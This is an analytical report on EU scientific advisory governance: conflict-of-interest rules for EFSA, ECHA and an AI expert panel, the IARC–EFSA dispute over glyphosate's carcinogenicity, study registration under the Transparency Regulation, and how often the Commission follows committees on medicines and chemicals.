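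In EFSA's latest recruitment round, 797 applicants reached the pass mark. If 46% of them had conflicts by the campaigners' definition, excluding them all would have left about 430 people, more than two for every seat. EFSA could probably have filled its panels, though with lower-scoring candidates on average. The shortage would be worse in some fields. For example, a panel that needs an expert on how chemicals leak out of plastic packaging may find that nearly all the specialists work with packaging companies. ECHA already struggles to fill its committees, so it would find it much harder than EFSA to exclude experts with conflicts.

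The campaigners point to medical research, where they say financial conflicts measurably affect scientists' conclusions. They also argue that a simple ban would save EFSA work, since staff would no longer have to weigh each interest against each panel's remit. It might also protect the experts, whom newspapers tend to treat as corrupt even though the agency appointed them under its own rules.

EFSA later reviewed how it was applying the 2017 reform, but it heard from few of the scientists the reform burdened. According to EFSA, the review consulted 12 staff members, three scientific experts, two representatives of organisations that received its grants, and the two other agencies. It also surveyed 52 employees, of whom 22 replied. Staff could describe how much work the screening took, but they were less likely to know which good candidates the rules had discouraged from applying.

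One compromise is to let experts with conflicts of interest give information but not take part in decisions. Corporate Europe Observatory recommends inviting industry scientists to hearings and leaving the discussion and drafting to people without financial ties, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer does. EMA adopted a similar approach after the scandals. Its "expert witnesses", who may have financial interests in a company, can only provide information and answer questions.

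Hearing conflicted experts as witnesses gives a committee much of their knowledge without giving them a vote. This works best if the remaining members know enough to notice when a witness leaves something out. In a very small field they may not, and the committee then depends on the conflicted expert as much as if that expert were a member. Hearing several witnesses with different interests, such as scientists from rival companies, would reduce that danger.

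The AI panel's rules are strict about current ties and more flexible about past ones. Under Article 10 of its founding regulation, members may not work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission applied this ban from the moment of application. It also asked candidates to declare jobs, consultancy and research support from the previous five years, and current investments of more than €10,000, or 5% of voting rights, in any one company with an interest in the panel's field. But the regulation has no general cooling-off period, so an engineer could apply the day after leaving an AI company. The Commission could then reject her, appoint her but keep her out of certain discussions and votes, or decide that she had no conflict. This flexibility is useful in a field where much of the expertise is inside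 a few companies, but it leaves Commission officials to decide cases that EFSA's two-year bar would settle automatically. The Commission must publish members' declarations and CVs, so outsiders can at least see which past ties it accepted.

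## What was disputed in the glyphosate assessment, and what changed afterwards?

Critics of the EU's assessment of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, objected mainly to the studies behind it. Conflict-of-interest rules cover the people on a committee but not the studies they read. Companies that sold glyphosate had commissioned most of the key safety tests and kept the full reports confidential, and the official assessment repeated text from their application. EFSA concluded in 2015 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, about eight months after a World Health Organization (WHO) agency had called it a probable carcinogen. EU assessors have reached the same conclusion in every review since, but in 2019 the EU changed its law so that outsiders can read the companies' studies.

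### The decisions so far

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2015 | The WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" |
| November 2015 | EFSA concludes that it is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |
| March 2017 | RAC, ECHA's risk committee, finds that the evidence does not justify classifying it as a carcinogen |
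| December 2017 | The Commission renews its approval for five years |
| March 2019 | The EU's General Court annuls EFSA's refusals to release company studies |
| March 2021 | New EU rules on the transparency of food-safety studies take effect |
| 2022 | RAC again decides against a cancer classification; in December the Commission extends the approval by a year because EFSA's new review is unfinished |
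| July 2023 | EFSA finds no "critical areas of concern" but lists gaps in the data |
| November 2023 | The Commission renews the approval for ten years |
| November 2025 | The General Court rules against the Commission over the one-year extension |
| September 2026 | RAC keeps its view after examining a new study in rats |

The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the weeds, and national authorities then license the products that contain it. One member state writes the first draft of the assessment. For the 2015 review this was Germany, whose Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on human health. EFSA then organised a review of the draft. The reviewers were EFSA scientists and experts nominated by member states, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015). The conclusion therefore differed from most EFSA opinions, which are adopted by panels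 of outside scientists.

Member states backed the 2017 renewal by a qualified majority only in the appeal committee, after the Commission had dropped its original plan to approve glyphosate for 15 years. In 2023 they voted in October and again in November. France and Germany abstained both times, and neither vote produced a qualified majority for or against renewal. The Commission then renewed the approval alone.

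EFSA's 2023 review found no critical health concerns for people, animals or the environment, according to Henderson in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*. But EFSA calls a concern critical only if it affects every proposed use of a substance. For 12 of the 23 proposed uses of glyphosate, it found a high long-term risk to wild mammals. It also lacked the data to finish assessing one impurity, the risk to water plants, and people's exposure through food, though it did not expect the missing food data to show unsafe levels. The Commission could therefore say that EFSA had found no reason to refuse approval, while opponents could object that the assessment was incomplete.

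### Hazard, mixtures and unpublished studies

Two weeks after EFSA published its conclusion in 2015, 96 scientists wrote to the EU's health commissioner to object. Their leader, Christopher Portier, worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and had advised IARC's review as a specialist. GMWatch, a website opposed to genetically modified crops, reported that the signatories included eight of the 17 members of IARC's working group. The Western Producer's *EU food safety watchdog hits back at scientists in glyphosate row* reported that they urged the Commission to "disregard the flawed EFSA finding". They also called for an open review of the literature.

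EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, replied on 13 January 2016. He said he strongly disagreed that EFSA had not applied "open and objective criteria", as quoted in Alberta Farmer Express' *EU food safety watchdog hits back in glyphosate safety row*. EFSA answered the scientific points one at a time in a long annex, *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier*.

IARC and EFSA disagreed about hazard, meaning whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all. EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard, and it cited ECHA guidance that the EU's criteria are closely linked to IARC's. RAC's classification also concerns hazard alone. The dispute with EFSA therefore can't be explained, as it often is, by saying that IARC assesses hazard while EFSA assesses the risk at the doses people actually encounter. That distinction does explain why a separate WHO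 panel on pesticide residues could conclude in May 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through food.

EFSA's reply also called IARC's reports a first step or "screening" assessment. IARC's director objected that readers could take this to mean the reports were preliminary or superficial (Wild (2016), in *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url*). The two agencies had been planning a meeting to discuss the science. In a later letter, Wild wrote that EFSA had still not corrected misleading statements on its website, and that doing so would have allowed the agencies to meet.

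The more important difference is that IARC considered studies of both pure glyphosate and the products farmers spray, whereas the EU reviewed only the pure substance. The products contain other chemicals, some of which help glyphosate get into the plant. Some products had damaged DNA in tests where pure glyphosate did not, so EFSA suspected the other ingredients and asked national authorities to examine each product. EU law divides the work this way, but it meant that EFSA did not answer the question many people were asking, whether Roundup causes cancer. In 2016 the Commission restricted one of the suspect ingredients, a tallow-based chemical called POE-tallowamine.

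The two bodies also read different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence. EU assessors had the companies' full reports, including five valid long-term animal studies that IARC knew of but did not assess. In mice, EFSA considered five studies and IARC two. EFSA complained that IARC had ignored Germany's detailed summaries of the newer studies, which had been public since April 2014. The EU's draft also left out several studies of people that IARC used, and the assessors added them later.

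### How to count tumours in mice

The two bodies often applied different statistical tests to the same animal data. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours respectively. A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the undosed one. If glyphosate had no effect, a difference as large as 4 to 0 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Scientists usually require less than 5%, so this result is not significant. A trend test checks whether tumours increase with dose across all four groups. A trend this strong would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the result of this test is significant.

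IARC relied on trend tests. EFSA gave more weight to pairwise tests, because the laboratories had designed the studies for those tests and scientists should choose their test before seeing the data. Choosing in advance matters because researchers who try several tests on many types of tumour will find some significant results by chance. But a trend test uses all the dose groups and can detect a gradual effect that a comparison of two groups misses. EFSA acknowledged that some trends were significant, but no valid study gave a significant result on both tests.

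EFSA then gave four reasons for discounting the trends:

- Results varied between studies and between the sexes.
- The extra tumours appeared only at very high doses, which can make animals ill enough to develop tumours for other reasons.
- Pathologists did not find the early changes in tissue that usually come before cancer.
- The numbers were within the range the same laboratory normally saw in untreated animals.

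In a 1983 study, for example, male mice on the highest dose had slightly more kidney tumours than the others. That dose was 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, nearly 10,000 times the daily intake EFSA considers acceptable for people. These mice lost weight and had changes in the liver and bladder. They also survived longer than the other groups, which gave them more time to develop tumours. Three later studies in the same strain found no dose-related increase in kidney tumours.

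The critics' best point concerned the fourth reason. Under IARC's rules, scientists should not generally dismiss a significant increase in tumours over a study's own untreated animals just because untreated animals in other studies have had as many. EFSA replied that it had not broken this rule, because none of the increases was significant in a pairwise test. The choice of test therefore determined both whether the increases were significant and whether the rule applied.

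### Farmers with lymphoma

The studies of people looked mainly at non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. An American study of pooled data found that 36 of 650 patients (5.5%) had been exposed to glyphosate, compared with 61 of 1,933 people without the disease (3.2%). Before adjustment for other causes, the odds of exposure were about 1.8 times as high among the patients. A second study, which followed people over time, found almost no difference. Lymphoma developed in 71 of 41,035 exposed people (0.17%) and 21 of 13,280 unexposed people (0.16%).

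The critics thought the first study was more informative because it had seven times as many patients. Portier (2016) gives the second study's estimate as a relative risk of 1.1, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 1.9, so the result was compatible with a risk between 30% lower and 90% higher. EFSA answered that the combined analysis IARC relied on gave the second study more weight (21%) than the first (15%).

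EFSA also pointed out that farmers handle many chemicals. The same combined analysis had examined 14 groups of pesticides and linked nine of them, or at least one pesticide within them, to lymphoma. Some pesticides may appear linked to lymphoma only because farmers who used them also used another that causes it. Several pesticides may also cause lymphoma themselves, and these studies can't easily separate the two explanations. IARC called the human evidence "limited". EU experts, except those from one member state, called it "very limited" and therefore insufficient.

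The wording mattered because it had legal consequences. The EU puts a substance in Category 1A if human evidence shows that it causes cancer, in 1B if animal evidence does, and in Category 2 if it is only a suspected carcinogen. IARC had found "sufficient" evidence in animals. According to GMWatch, a pesticide with sufficient animal evidence belongs in Category 1B under EU law, and companies generally cannot sell pesticides in Category 1. If EU assessors had read the mouse data as IARC did, politicians would have had little left to decide. By choosing between two statistical tests, the scientists therefore came close to making the political decision that the EU tries to keep separate from their work.

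Both sides later defended their positions in scientific journals, Portier's group in 2016 and EFSA and BfR staff in 2017 (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*). In May 2017 Portier told the Commission's president that the EU had overlooked tumours in the companies' own studies. BfR, which had written the disputed draft, helped EFSA and ECHA reject this complaint in July, according to BfR's *Glyphosate* (2017).

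### Text copied from the application

In January 2019 Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the environmental group Global 2000, published a comparison of BfR's draft with the companies' application. Members of the European Parliament had commissioned it. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden classed 50.1% of the text in the chapters reviewing published studies of glyphosate's health effects as plagiarism, including whole pages. BfR had also copied the companies' explanation of how they had judged the literature and presented it as its own approach.

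BfR replied that assessors commonly reuse passages from an application once they have checked them and agree with them. This is reasonable for a description of how many rats a laboratory used, since rewriting it would not make it more accurate, but not for a judgement that an independent study is unreliable. A company has an obvious interest in that judgement, and readers of BfR's draft could not tell that a company had written it. The comparison does not prove that BfR failed to check the passages, but outsiders cannot tell whether it checked them.

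For the next review, the EU gave the first draft to four countries (France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden) instead of one. Four countries are less likely to all overlook the same mistake, but they may still all start from the companies' summaries.

### Ghostwriting

Lawyers for American cancer patients obtained internal Monsanto documents, which became public in 2017. Journalists called them the "Monsanto papers". In one email, an employee suggested that Monsanto could save money on a scientific paper by writing it itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000" this way.

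That paper, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, had concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Its journal retracted it in November 2025, eight years after the email came out. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) explains part of the delay. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's editors, said nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. By then other papers had cited the article 614 times, making it one of the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate.

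Van den Berg's main concern was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without being listed as authors. The authors may also have received undisclosed payments from the company (Nestle, 2026). Another criticism in the notice was that the authors had based their conclusions on cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and had ignored other long-term studies available at the time, according to US Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

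Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the paper's acknowledgements properly credited Monsanto's scientists. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. A group of toxicologists wants the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). In June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more glyphosate papers whose authors are mentioned in Monsanto's emails, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

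Regulators say they hardly relied on the paper. EFSA said in 2017 that it and a second suspect review were two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and that its experts had read the original studies behind both reviews. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it has reviewed more than 6,000 studies and will not use the paper in its next assessment.

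EFSA's answer is convincing but limited. A review adds no new experiments, so an assessor who has the original reports loses little by setting it aside. The retraction therefore damages the wider scientific literature more than it damages EFSA's conclusion, because other researchers, doctors and journalists had only the review. But many of the original reports also came from Monsanto and its competitors.

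### Two cases about secret studies

Anthony Tweedale, a researcher who worked with campaign groups, asked EFSA in 2014 for two studies it had used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate. Heidi Hautala, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, and three colleagues later asked for the methods and results of the cancer studies. EFSA withheld most of what they wanted, mainly to protect companies' commercial interests. The applicants challenged the refusals in the General Court, which ruled for them in both *Tweedale* and *Hautala* on 7 March 2019.

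EU law normally lets an agency weigh a company's commercial interests against the public's interest in reading a document. But if environmental information "relates to emissions into the environment", the law presumes that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the company's interests. EFSA argued that a laboratory study of rats was not about emissions. The Court disagreed, because farmers release glyphosate into the environment by spraying it, and people need to know what it does as well as how much is sprayed to understand what that release means for them. The Court therefore treated studies of glyphosate's effects on health as information relating to emissions.

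The judgments helped with pesticides because users deliberately spread them outdoors. They helped less with products such as food flavourings, which mostly stay in the food. Requests were also slow. Tweedale waited almost five years for a ruling, and the Commission had renewed the approval by then.

In 2017 more than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition asking the Commission to ban glyphosate and to have public authorities commission the safety studies. The Commission refused the ban and left companies to pay for their own tests, but promised to make those tests more transparent. This led to Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, usually called the Transparency Regulation, which reaches beyond glyphosate and applies to applications submitted to EFSA since 27 March 2021.

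### Registering studies before they start

Publication alone would not have stopped a company from hiding bad results. Suppose a chemical is harmful, and each study has an even chance of detecting the harm. A company that runs four studies has a 94% chance of getting at least one that finds no harm. If it submits only the studies that find no harm, assessors may reach the wrong conclusion even if they examine every page honestly.

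Under the Transparency Regulation, companies and laboratories must therefore notify EFSA of each study before it begins, including the laboratory and the planned dates. When the application arrives, EFSA compares it with the register of notified studies. If a study appears in only one of them, the company must give a good reason. Without one, the application is inadmissible, and the company can lose at least six months before EFSA considers it again, which is a considerable penalty for a firm waiting to sell a product.

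EFSA also has to publish the studies in an application once it accepts the application as valid, without waiting for a request. Companies may ask it to withhold some details, such as how they make a product, but they must show that publication would significantly harm them. EFSA then asks the public whether other relevant data exist. An academic who has found tumours in rats can report them before EFSA reaches its conclusion, whereas Portier's group wrote its letter afterwards.

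The third change provides ways to check studies that people still distrust after reading them. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded verification study. Commission inspectors may also visit laboratories to check that they follow the required standards.

There is good evidence that the register addresses a real problem. In 2023 the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén compared the studies that companies had submitted to US and EU regulators on whether pesticides harm the developing brain. Companies had given the US regulator 35 such studies, but had not given nine of them to the EU. All of these predated the register, so they don't show whether it works. It would be fairly easy to test that in a few years by repeating the comparison for studies begun after March 2021.

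Glyphosate can't provide the test yet. The companies submitted their latest renewal application in 2020, before the new rules applied, and the approval that followed lasts until 2033. The register also contains little about older products, because most of their studies began before it existed. It can't show, for example, whether a company concealed a rat study in the 1990s.

### New studies and lawsuits

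In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an independent cancer research centre in Italy, published a large study of rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth. Its scientists reported several kinds of malignant tumour, including leukaemia, even at doses the EU considers safe. RAC reviewed the study, held a public consultation in March 2026 and decided on 8 September that it had no reason to change its 2022 opinion. It promised to publish a full explanation within a few months, according to Henderson. Until then, outsiders can't assess its reasoning. This looks like the kind of conflict lawmakers created verification studies to resolve, but RAC settled it by reviewing existing evidence.

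In November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released reviews of the animal and human evidence and concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were generally small and other studies did not always find them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from a campaign group, presents this conclusion as support for IARC and a rebuke to the EPA. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the same reviews broadly support the regulators, because the two best studies of people found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and most of the tumours in the Ramazzini rats occurred at the highest dose.

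That dose was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, far more than anyone eats. But EU assessors had set the acceptable intake by treating that dose as harmless to animals and dividing it by 100 for safety. If it does cause tumours, the EU may need to lower the limit. After 11 years of argument, the evidence seems to support a small risk or none from glyphosate for most people, with more doubt about those who spray it for a living.

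The courts have dealt with procedure more than with cancer. The Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that protects bees, challenged the one-year extension that the Commission granted in 2022, before the new risk assessment was complete. The General Court ruled in the foundation's favour on 19 November 2025. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Court held that extensions must not be automatic and that the Commission has to examine whether late or incomplete data from the manufacturers caused the delay. The ruling matters well beyond glyphosate, because a company would otherwise gain from supplying its data slowly. The Commission replied that the ten-year renewal had made the question irrelevant, and the foundation sued again on 16 September 2026 to make the Commission act.

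The General Court heard a separate challenge to the ten-year renewal in April 2026, with Bayer's lawyer supporting the Commission, but had not ruled by 30 October, according to *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026), a page by Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought the case. In the United States, Bayer won at the Supreme Court in June, in a case decided on legal authority and not on whether glyphosate causes cancer (Maurin (2026), in *Pestizid unter Krebsverdacht*). Britain, which now runs its own assessments, opened a 60-day consultation on its draft assessment on 3 December and extended glyphosate's approval to December 2027 in the meantime (HSE, *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026)).

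### Working from the company's own data

EFSA answered the ghostwriting charge by saying that it had read the original company studies. This was a good defence of its diligence, but it also showed how much EFSA depended on the companies, which chose and paid the laboratories and for years also decided who else could read the results.

Under this arrangement, companies pay for long animal studies that public funders might never commission, and assessors get the full reports, so they can check statistical results instead of trusting a summary. This is why EFSA had more evidence than IARC in 2015. But it could not prove to sceptics that the extra evidence was sound, because they were not allowed to see it. Secrecy protected the companies' investment but damaged the agency's credibility, and EFSA is still arguing about a conclusion that it might have defended more easily if the studies had been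 public.

Openness would have shown sooner that IARC and EFSA disagreed about statistical tests and dose levels, which other scientists can debate, and not about whether someone was hiding something. It would not have ended the dispute, since they disagreed even about mouse data they both had. Independent experiments would have helped too, but the Ramazzini results came out two years after the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval for ten years.

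The EU could adopt the register for AI models more easily than the long animal study. An AI company can test a model many times before release and report only the runs that went well, so the problem behind the 94% figure applies to its safety tests as much as to a pesticide maker's. If the AI Office required companies to register their main safety tests in advance and report every result, the scientific panel could at least count the registered tests whose results it had not seen.

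## How often does the Commission follow its committees?

The European Commission nearly always ends up following its scientific committees' advice. In the first six years of the EU's central system for authorising medicines, all 262 decisions matched the committee's opinion. The figures for food and chemicals are less complete, but open rejection seems rare there too. The Commission can still weaken advice by acting late, asking the committee to reconsider, or adding conditions and exceptions, none of which would show up in a count of how often final decisions match opinions.

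### The record for medicines

*Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (Gehring and Krapohl, 2007) examines how the EU authorised drugs after the central procedure began in 1995. Drawing on a 2001 Commission report, Gehring and Krapohl found that no draft decision had departed from the opinion of EMA's committee for human medicines, now called the CHMP, and they knew of none since that had.

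The member states were almost as passive, approving all 262 decisions. They approved 253 in writing, under a procedure in which a draft passes unless a government objects within 30 days. They approved the other nine at meetings, four unanimously and five by qualified majority.

That count is now 25 years old, and the Commission has not always followed its committees since then. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission drafted a refusal in July 2011 for Orphacol, a drug for rare liver disorders that the CHMP had twice recommended. The General Court annulled the refusal two years later, as Brick Court Chambers' *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (2013) reports.

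The Commission also follows advice to take a drug off the market. In June 2026 the CHMP recommended revoking the authorisation of Tavneos, a treatment for a rare autoimmune disease, because, according to EMA, its benefits were "no longer proven to outweigh its risks". Regulators had found serious breaches of protocol in the drug's main trial (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). The Commission revoked the authorisation in early August, so it can act within about two months even when a company loses a product as a result.

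### Food and chemicals

Member states deadlocked over genetically modified food every time up to 2017, so the Commission decided alone. In 2018 the appeal committee deadlocked on 12 drafts from across health and consumer policy, and the Commission adopted 11 of them.

The 12 were all drafts that the Commission had already decided to put forward, so 11 out of 12 (92%) is not the share of EFSA opinions that it followed. The count leaves out any case in which the Commission disliked an opinion and never wrote a draft.

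The chemicals committees, RAC and SEAC, have supported authorisation in almost all the applications processed so far, according to a Commission reply quoted in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of June 2025. The Commission has therefore had few negative opinions to follow. Under internal guidelines, the two departments that draft the decisions should in principle follow the committees. The Commission may depart from an opinion if it obtains a further one from the same committee or other evidence of at least equal weight. The Ombudsman understood that the Commission had never relied on such other evidence.

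The Commission sometimes proposes refusals, and it gave the Ombudsman seven recent examples. In two of them, the applicants withdrew before it could adopt a decision. A committee's opinion can support an application overall while reporting large gaps in the evidence, and the Commission must consider both the gaps and the conclusion. It can therefore refuse an application the committee supported while relying on the committee's own text. This makes "following" a committee harder to define for chemicals than for drugs.

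The inquiry covered only authorisations, not EU-wide restrictions. The Commission says it increasingly prefers restrictions because they don't require an application from each company. The Ombudsman objected that the Commission should not avoid requiring authorisations merely for administrative convenience.

### Late decisions on dangerous chemicals

Under REACH, the Commission has three months to draft a decision after RAC and SEAC deliver their opinions. It took 14.5 months on average, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* of October 2024. By February 2024, the EU had completed 189 authorisation procedures, 38 of them within a year of the committees' opinions. The rest took up to 54 months, and a further 31 procedures had been open for more than 18 months.

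Delay matters because a company that applied on time may usually keep using the substance until the Commission decides. If RAC concludes that a metal-plating firm can use a carcinogen only if it measures its workers' exposure every year, that condition does not bind the firm until the Commission grants the authorisation. If the committees instead advise refusal, delay lets the firm continue the use they advised against for longer.

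The Ombudsman and the Commission disagreed about the cause. The Commission blamed the number of applications, disputes among member states and new court rulings. It had adopted 10 to 20 decisions a year when the system started in 2014 and prepared more than 90 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*. The Ombudsman put more of the blame on how the Commission organised its work. The Commission's environment and industry departments draft the decisions jointly, which the Commission itself called unusual.

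Volume must explain some of the delay, but there is reason to doubt that it explains most of it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the internal measures it introduced in 2018 to meet the three-month limit had worked only for uncontroversial files. If staff shortages were the main problem, those files should have been late too.

Applicants may also have contributed to the delays. ECHA first checked only whether "all the boxes have been ticked" in an application, not whether the information was good enough. After inspecting 12 files, the Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies were deliberately submitting thin applications to gain time. She wanted the Commission to dismiss such applications quickly, but the Commission replied that this would lead to lawsuits. In June 2025, a new Ombudsman upheld the finding of maladministration.

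Politics can also affect a decision during the wait. The Commission told the Ombudsman that governments' positions and the chance of a qualified majority were "key elements" when it chose specific measures for a new draft. It can therefore accept the committees' overall conclusion but adjust the conditions to suit national ministries. It also used to attach conditions to make up for serious flaws in an application, such as a poor analysis of alternatives. It acknowledged that it should have refused such applications, and says it stopped the practice after losing in court.

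Outsiders find it hard to trace this influence because the committee of member states deliberates in private. The Commission once refused to release governments' positions on guidance for assessing pesticides' risks to bees, and the Ombudsman issued a recommendation in that case too. Because such guidance affects which tests companies must run, a government that delays it can weaken many later assessments without voting against a scientific opinion.

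### Asking the committee to look again

The Commission can also send an opinion back to the committee that wrote it. It did this twice with the CHMP in 2024 and 2025. The committee held its position both times, and the Commission eventually followed it.

Translarna is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. In 2014 the EU authorised it on condition that its maker, PTC Therapeutics, carried out more studies. Two later studies failed to confirm that it worked. The second tested the drug in the boys most likely to benefit. Over 18 months, the distance they could walk in six minutes fell by 82 metres with the drug and 90 metres with a placebo, according to EMA's *Translarna*. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time.

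The CHMP advised against renewing Translarna's authorisation in September 2023 and repeated its advice in January 2024. That May the Commission declined to adopt the opinion and asked the committee to consider further evidence, including data from patients' ordinary treatment. *EC calls for CHMP to re-evaluate Translarna opinion* (The Pharma Letter, 2024) reported that the share price of PTC, the drug's maker, rose by more than 21% on the news. The second review was also partly due to a court ruling in March, which led EMA to convene a new group of neurology advisers.

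The committee reached the same conclusion in June 2024, and again when the company asked it to re-examine the case. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, 14 months after the opinion it had declined to adopt. PTC Therapeutics told families in its *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) that the Commission had pointed to a mechanism through which individual countries might still allow access.

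The CHMP changed its advice on lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug sold as Leqembi, without the Commission asking it to. In July 2024 it advised against approval because it thought the risk of serious side effects outweighed a modest slowing of mental decline. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face a higher risk of severe side effects.

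The Commission then asked whether new safety data required the CHMP to update its opinion and whether the safety instructions were clear enough. The CHMP replied in February 2025 that its opinion needed no update, according to EMA's *Summary of opinion* (2024). It had adopted the November opinion by majority vote but reaffirmed it by consensus, as Alzheimer Europe (2025) noted in a letter to the health commissioner.

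Member states failed to reach a qualified majority on lecanemab on 21 March, and the appeal committee also returned "no opinion" on 7 April, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025). The Commission then approved the drug on its own on 15 April, as Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission approves first disease-modifying treatment for Alzheimer’s disease in the EU* (2025) reports. The decision came 152 days after the favourable opinion, compared with the 67 days that EMA says is normal.

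The two delays had opposite effects because Translarna was already on sale and lecanemab was not. Boys could go on receiving Translarna, which the committee considered unproven, while patients waited for lecanemab, which it had recommended. How much a delay weakens an opinion therefore depends on what the law allows in the meantime.

Translarna also shows how much a follow rate depends on the method of counting. The CHMP sent the Commission two final opinions against renewal, and the Commission adopted only the second. It therefore followed the committee one time out of two if we count opinions, and one out of one if we count finished cases.

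### Why agreement is hard to interpret

A high rate of agreement may mean that a committee's advice constrains the Commission, that most files are easy, or that committees recommend what they expect the Commission to accept. Easy files alone can make the overall rate a poor guide to how much the advice constrains the Commission. In the invented figures below, the Commission follows the committee in every easy file, but in disputed files it prefers a different result and sometimes overrides the committee.

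| Easy files | Disputed files | Disputed files in which the Commission follows the committee | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 97.5% |
| 750 | 250 | 225 (90%) | 97.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 475 (95%) | 97.5% |

When the Commission and the committee disagree, the Commission overrules the committee half the time in the top row and hardly ever in the bottom row. Someone who knew only the overall rate could not tell the two committees apart.

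Drug companies withdraw many difficult applications before they reach the Commission. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* counted 330 withdrawals at EMA between 2006 and 2024. In 288 of them, the CHMP had not recommended approval because the company had not convincingly shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. If those companies had persisted, the Commission would have received about 15 more difficult cases a year.

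Those withdrawals make the follow rate less informative, but they are some evidence of the committee's power, because a company that expected the Commission to overrule the CHMP would have reason to continue. Only 16 of the 330 applicants withdrew after a favourable opinion, mostly for strategic or economic reasons. The evidence is not conclusive, since a company may withdraw to avoid a formal refusal and return with better data.

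Chemical companies have the opposite incentive. Many can keep using their substance while their application is open, so they gain little by withdrawing a weak application.

Gehring and Krapohl studied why the Commission agreed with the medicines committee so consistently. They analysed the procedure and the case law, interviewed officials at EMA and the German medicines authority, and checked how the committee had adopted the 242 opinions published by the end of 2002. It had adopted 219 of them (90%) by consensus and voted on the other 23. The researchers reasoned that members bargaining for their own countries would have outvoted one another more often, and concluded that the members mostly agreed on the science.

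That is a reasonable reading, but consensus can have other causes. Members may defer to the rapporteur, who knows the file best, or avoid an opinion they expect governments to resist. Gehring and Krapohl acknowledge in their discussion of theory that an agency may adapt to its overseers' wishes without their intervention. Southwood's committee on mad cow disease did much the same when it left out a measure it thought the ministry would reject.

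Their comparison with the earlier system is better evidence that the procedure mattered. Before the reform of 1993, each country was supposed to recognise drug authorisations from the others, but governments regularly refused. After it, many of the same governments accepted every decision based on the central committee's opinions. Neither easy applications nor government indifference can fully explain that change. But the reform introduced a joint committee, a new voting procedure and a central decision all at once, so the comparison does not show which of them made the difference.

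Gehring and Krapohl think several features worked together. Companies apply directly to EMA, so the Commission can't avoid the committee or consult a more agreeable one. The members come from national regulators, which makes it awkward for a government to dispute an opinion its own experts helped write. The average application was about 250,000 pages long, and neither the Commission nor the committee of member states had the scientific staff to recheck it.

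The law also limits the grounds on which the Commission can disagree with its committees. Apart from narrow moral exceptions, a decision on a drug may rest only on its quality, safety and efficacy, so the Commission cannot refuse a drug that meets these criteria for being too expensive. If it did, the company could sue. The Commission's answers on chemicals support this part of the explanation, since it told the Ombudsman that it feared legal challenges if it refused applications that RAC and SEAC had supported.

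The committee also limited its own freedom by publishing guidelines on how it would judge drugs, 146 of which were in force by June 2003. Members who wanted to please the Commission or a company would have had to explain why they were departing from them.

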